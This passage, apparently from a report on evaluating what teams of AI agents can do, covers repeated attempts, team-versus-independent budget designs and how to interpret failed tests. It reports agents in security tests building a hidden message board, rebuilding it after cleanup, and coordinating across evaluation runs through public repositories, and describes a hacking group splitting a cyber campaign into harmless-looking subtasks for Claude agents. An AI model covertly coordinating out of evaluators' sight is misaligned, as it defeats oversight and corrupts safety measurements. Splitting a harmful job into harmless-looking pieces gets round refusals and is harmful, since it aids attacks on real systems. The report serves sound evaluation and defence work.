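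METR found a similar pattern in real data. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, the task length at which METR expected it to succeed half the time. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at each task had a 50% chance of success, six attempts would solve 98% of the tasks. In METR's data, repeated attempts solved about two thirds.

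An estimate of 20% for the model in the example could still be much too low. Suppose the model solves the other four fifths of the tasks 1% of the time instead of never. Its average rises only from 5% to 5.8%, which a small test wouldn't detect, but 100 attempts now solve 63% of those tasks and 71% of all tasks. To be 95% confident that the success rate on a particular task is below 1%, evaluators would need to see about 300 failures in a row. Six straight failures would happen 94% of the time even if the rate were exactly 1%.

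Communication could also raise the figure, since Park and colleagues' teams often won a puzzle game that the same agent never won alone. If teamwork let our model solve a quarter of the tasks a lone agent can't solve, the total would rise from 20% to 40%, assuming a perfect judge.

A single-agent score of about 5% is therefore compatible with anything from 10% to 99% for 100 instances. A few runs of each task are enough to narrow the range. With six runs per task, a model that has a 5% chance on every task will solve about 26% of tasks at least once and 3% at least twice. A model that also scores 5% overall but can solve only a fifth of the tasks will solve about 16% at least once and 9% at least twice. Repeated successes on the same few tasks are a sign that extra attempts won't add much.

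### Runs that turn out to be connected

These calculations also assume that separate runs don't affect each other. During the security tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used an internal package manager, which distributes software, to set up a hidden message board. Anderson notes that agents used exploits (ways to use a security flaw) that others had shared, and that they might have failed without them. In other security tests, AISI found that instances of Claude Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in different evaluation runs.

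An evaluator who didn't notice this would give a lone agent credit for the work of a group. The number of successes would also be misleading, because one agent's discovery could turn ten failures into ten successes that look independent.

Evaluators can reduce the risk by giving each run its own copy of anything several runs could write to, including software stores and online accounts. Cleaning up between runs isn't enough. OpenAI cleared the first message board without noticing it, and the agents eventually set it up again. Evaluators also have to search the traces for messages between runs.

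### What evaluators test now

Most published evaluations are still built around single agents. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented METR's latest tests of public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

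To estimate a model's time horizon, its best-known measure, METR puts the model into a scaffold that it chooses and adjusts on a small set of practice tasks. It then launches six independent runs of each test task, with limits on tokens and time, and checks afterwards for cheating and for runs that needed a larger budget. These runs give some information about best@6 but none about what six communicating agents would do. A time horizon may still include some teamwork, because METR lists Claude Code among its possible scaffolds, and Claude Code can start subagents if the evaluators leave that feature on.

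Evaluators also have little time before a model's release. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, it relied mainly on what it knew about earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It had access to the model for 10 business days and ran a few tests of its own. METR says that an ordinary time-horizon evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, so a full study of different team sizes and budgets would hardly fit in that time.

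AISI now tests models at several compute budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks, and reports both how reliably they succeed and how hard a task they can solve at each budget. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget", beyond which a model stops solving harder tasks. But the parallel attempts in its analysis are independent, so the results show what extra compute adds but not what communication between the attempts would add.

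#### The tests for Claude Opus 5

The most detailed team tests published by a developer are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes how the company tested the model before release. Anthropic compared a single agent with two kinds of team. In one, five or ten peer agents all saw the full task and could message each other, and one of them was responsible for coordination. In the other, a lead agent could start any number of subagents, each of which saw only the lead's instructions.

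On the web-search test BrowseComp, the team of ten scored 93.6%, 3.1 percentage points above the best single agent. The team of five was 5.6 times as fast as a single agent with a budget of 10 million tokens, and the team of ten was 5.9 times as fast. The five extra agents therefore added very little speed but increased the cost.

Anthropic also used ProgramBench, in which agents receive a working program and its documentation, but not its source code, and must write code that behaves the same way. A team of five reached a score of 0.6 in less than half the time a single agent needed. The lead with subagents was usually slower than the team of five but got the highest final score.

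The comparison didn't match compute, since each agent could use a million tokens and the team of five could therefore use five million. Anthropic partly corrects for this by grading the unfinished programs at intervals and plotting the scores against the whole team's token use, and it says that the team is faster but uses more tokens. It reports no results for five independent agents, so we can't tell how much of the final score came from communication and how much from extra work.

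The speed figures may also leave out a coordination loss, the time agents spend waiting for each other. Anthropic converted each agent's tokens into seconds, added the time its tools took, and used the total for the slowest agent. It didn't use actual elapsed time, which depends on how busy its servers are. Suppose one agent works for an hour and another then spends an hour building on the result. The estimate is one hour, because each agent was active for an hour, but the job took two. The estimate would be correct if time spent waiting for a message counts as tool time, but Anthropic doesn't specify whether it does.

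#### How rare such tests are

In August 2026, Anderson argued on behalf of the Cooperative AI Foundation that current evaluations don't measure what groups of agents can do or tend to do. Anderson said that the Opus 5 system card included some basic tests of team capability, and that the only other multi-agent test in any company's system cards, including OpenAI's, was the business simulation Vending Bench Arena.

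That slightly understates earlier work. A personal blog post, *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025), describes a search test from November 2025 in which Opus 4.5 directed other Claude models. The criticism still seems fair. The tests of Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 covered web search and rebuilding programs, so they give little evidence about whether a team could carry out a cyberattack or a long research project that a single agent could not. Anderson adds that even if a test of one agent produces the same worrying behaviour, it can't show how that behaviour would develop in a group.

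### A better way to measure teams

An evaluation of many instances should vary the number of agents and the total budget separately. This table shows how many tokens each agent gets in a fairly small study of this kind.

| Total budget | 1 agent | 4 agents | 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 4 million | 1 million | 250,000 |
| 16 million | 16 million | 4 million | 1 million |
| 64 million | 64 million | 16 million | 4 million |

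Each row compares team sizes at matched compute. The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows the effect of adding agents while each keeps 4 million tokens. On the puzzle games, Park and colleagues' teams overtook independent agents only after each agent had written about 400,000 tokens. Each of the 16 agents in the top row has fewer than that, so an evaluator who tested only that row might wrongly conclude that large teams are useless.

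For every combination with more than one agent, evaluators should run the agents as a team and independently, to separate the effect of communication from that of extra attempts. Comparing the independent agents with one agent that has the whole budget shows whether it is better to make several attempts or to work longer on one. Evaluators should report the independent agents' score when a perfect judge picks the best attempt, and their score with the best selection method available to a real user. Reporting only the perfect judge's score can be unfair to the team, which usually has to hand in a single result.

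Evaluators should try several scaffolds, such as a lead with workers, a peer team with shared files, and a design the agents choose themselves. They should pick the best scaffold on practice tasks and then test it on new ones, because the highest practice score is likely to be an overestimate. If three scaffolds are equally good and each score has a standard error of 5 percentage points, the highest score will average about 4 points above their true level.

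Evaluators should also describe their elicitation, the effort they made to bring out the model's full ability. A score of 10% after an afternoon with one prompt means something very different from 10% after three months of improving prompts and training the model for teamwork. AISI's *Science of Evaluations* series includes a structured protocol for elicitation experiments and explains why AISI analyses transcripts of its agents' runs.

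Evaluators who read a team's traces can report a range instead of a single score. Suppose a team fails 80 of 100 runs. For each failure, the evaluators give one agent the part that went wrong, along with everything the team knew, and that agent succeeds in 50 cases. The team's score is 20%, but better coordination might have raised it to as much as 70%. That 70% is a high estimate, because a run that got past one failure might have run into another. Reading the traces can also reveal human help, cheating and contact between runs.

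These measurements use many tokens because a run by a team of 16 counts as one observation, just like a run by one agent. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 20% and 40%, evaluators need about 80 runs of each kind. At 64 million tokens per run, 80 team runs use about 5 billion tokens. Very long tasks use far more tokens per run. AISI cites a test in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress on rebuilding a program, a task that would have taken an engineer weeks.

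Grading unfinished work during one large run, as Anthropic did, gives results for a whole range of budgets. It can underestimate results at small budgets, though, because an agent that expects to have 64 million tokens may use the first 4 million to explore. AISI is also working on ways to forecast high-budget results from cheaper runs. For single agents, such forecasts can build on AISI's March 2026 finding that success on its cyber tasks rises by about the same amount each time the token budget doubles. Teams may be harder to forecast, since communication can lower results at small budgets and raise them at large ones.

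### What a failed team shows

When a team succeeds at a dangerous task, and nobody helped it or leaked the answers, evaluators know that the model can do the task in at least one set-up. They learn much less from a failure, because the agents may lack the ability, or they may have had a poor scaffold, too few tokens or bad luck.

How much a failure should reassure people depends on how likely the test was to reveal the ability. Let $P$ be the probability, before the test, that some well-organised team of these agents could do the task. Let $e$ be the probability that the evaluators' team would succeed if so. After the team fails, the probability becomes

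$$P(\text{capable} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{P\,(1-e)}{1 - P\,e}$$

Suppose $P$ is 50%. A failure lowers the probability to 41% if the test had only a 30% chance of revealing the ability, and to 9% if it had a 90% chance. Nobody knows $e$ exactly, but evaluators can estimate it roughly by giving the same team harmless tasks of similar length that other teams have already solved. If the team fails most of those too, its failure on the dangerous task is very weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

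A score that stops rising with the budget is stronger evidence than one failed run. On HealthBench, a test of medical questions, AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual budget. But success on a single long task can stay at zero as the budget grows and then jump. The simulated network took at least 30 million tokens, so runs with budgets of 1, 5 and 10 million would all have failed completely, which would have looked like a plateau. Evaluators can partly avoid this by also scoring how far the agents got.

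Some coordination failures may help an attacker. A worker agent that sees only a narrow brief can't tell what the job is for. This is a handicap when the client wants a good report, but it may also keep the agent from refusing a harmful task. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude for cyber espionage. According to Anderson, the group had Claude break the campaign into harmless-looking tasks and then gave these to other Claude agents. Testers who give one agent the whole request and record a refusal would miss this danger.

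#### Tasks that divide easily

A team's failure is least reassuring about what many agents can do when the task divides into independent parts. Searching for software vulnerabilities is the clearest example. Suppose a single agent has a 2% chance of finding a serious flaw in any one component of a large system with 500 components. An attacker who runs one agent on each component, with no communication between them, will find ten flaws on average, and the chance of finding at least one is over 99.99% if the searches are independent. If evaluators put 50 of the same agents in a team and the agents spent most of their time arguing over who should search what, the poor result would show only that organizing them as a team worked badly.

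The 2% is an average, so the warning from the earlier example applies here too. Perhaps only 20 of the 500 components have flaws that this model can find, and further copies will keep finding those. But an attacker may need only one of these flaws, whereas the defenders have to fix them all. In Anthropic's experiment with 45 agents, the team and the independent agents used similar numbers of tokens per flaw when they searched the same code, so an attacker would have lost little by running the agents independently.

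A whole attack is harder to divide than a search for flaws, because each step may depend on access gained in the one before. Anderson expects coordination to help more with a whole attack. Several agents can do more before the defenders respond, and they can use each other's discoveries to decide what to look for, which makes it easier to combine flaws into a working attack. If a team fails at a complete attack even with generous budgets and several scaffolds, that is therefore some evidence that the model can't yet manage one. It is almost no evidence about how many flaws the same agents could find separately. Evaluators should measure that by running independent agents and counting the distinct flaws they find as the number of agents and the budget grow.
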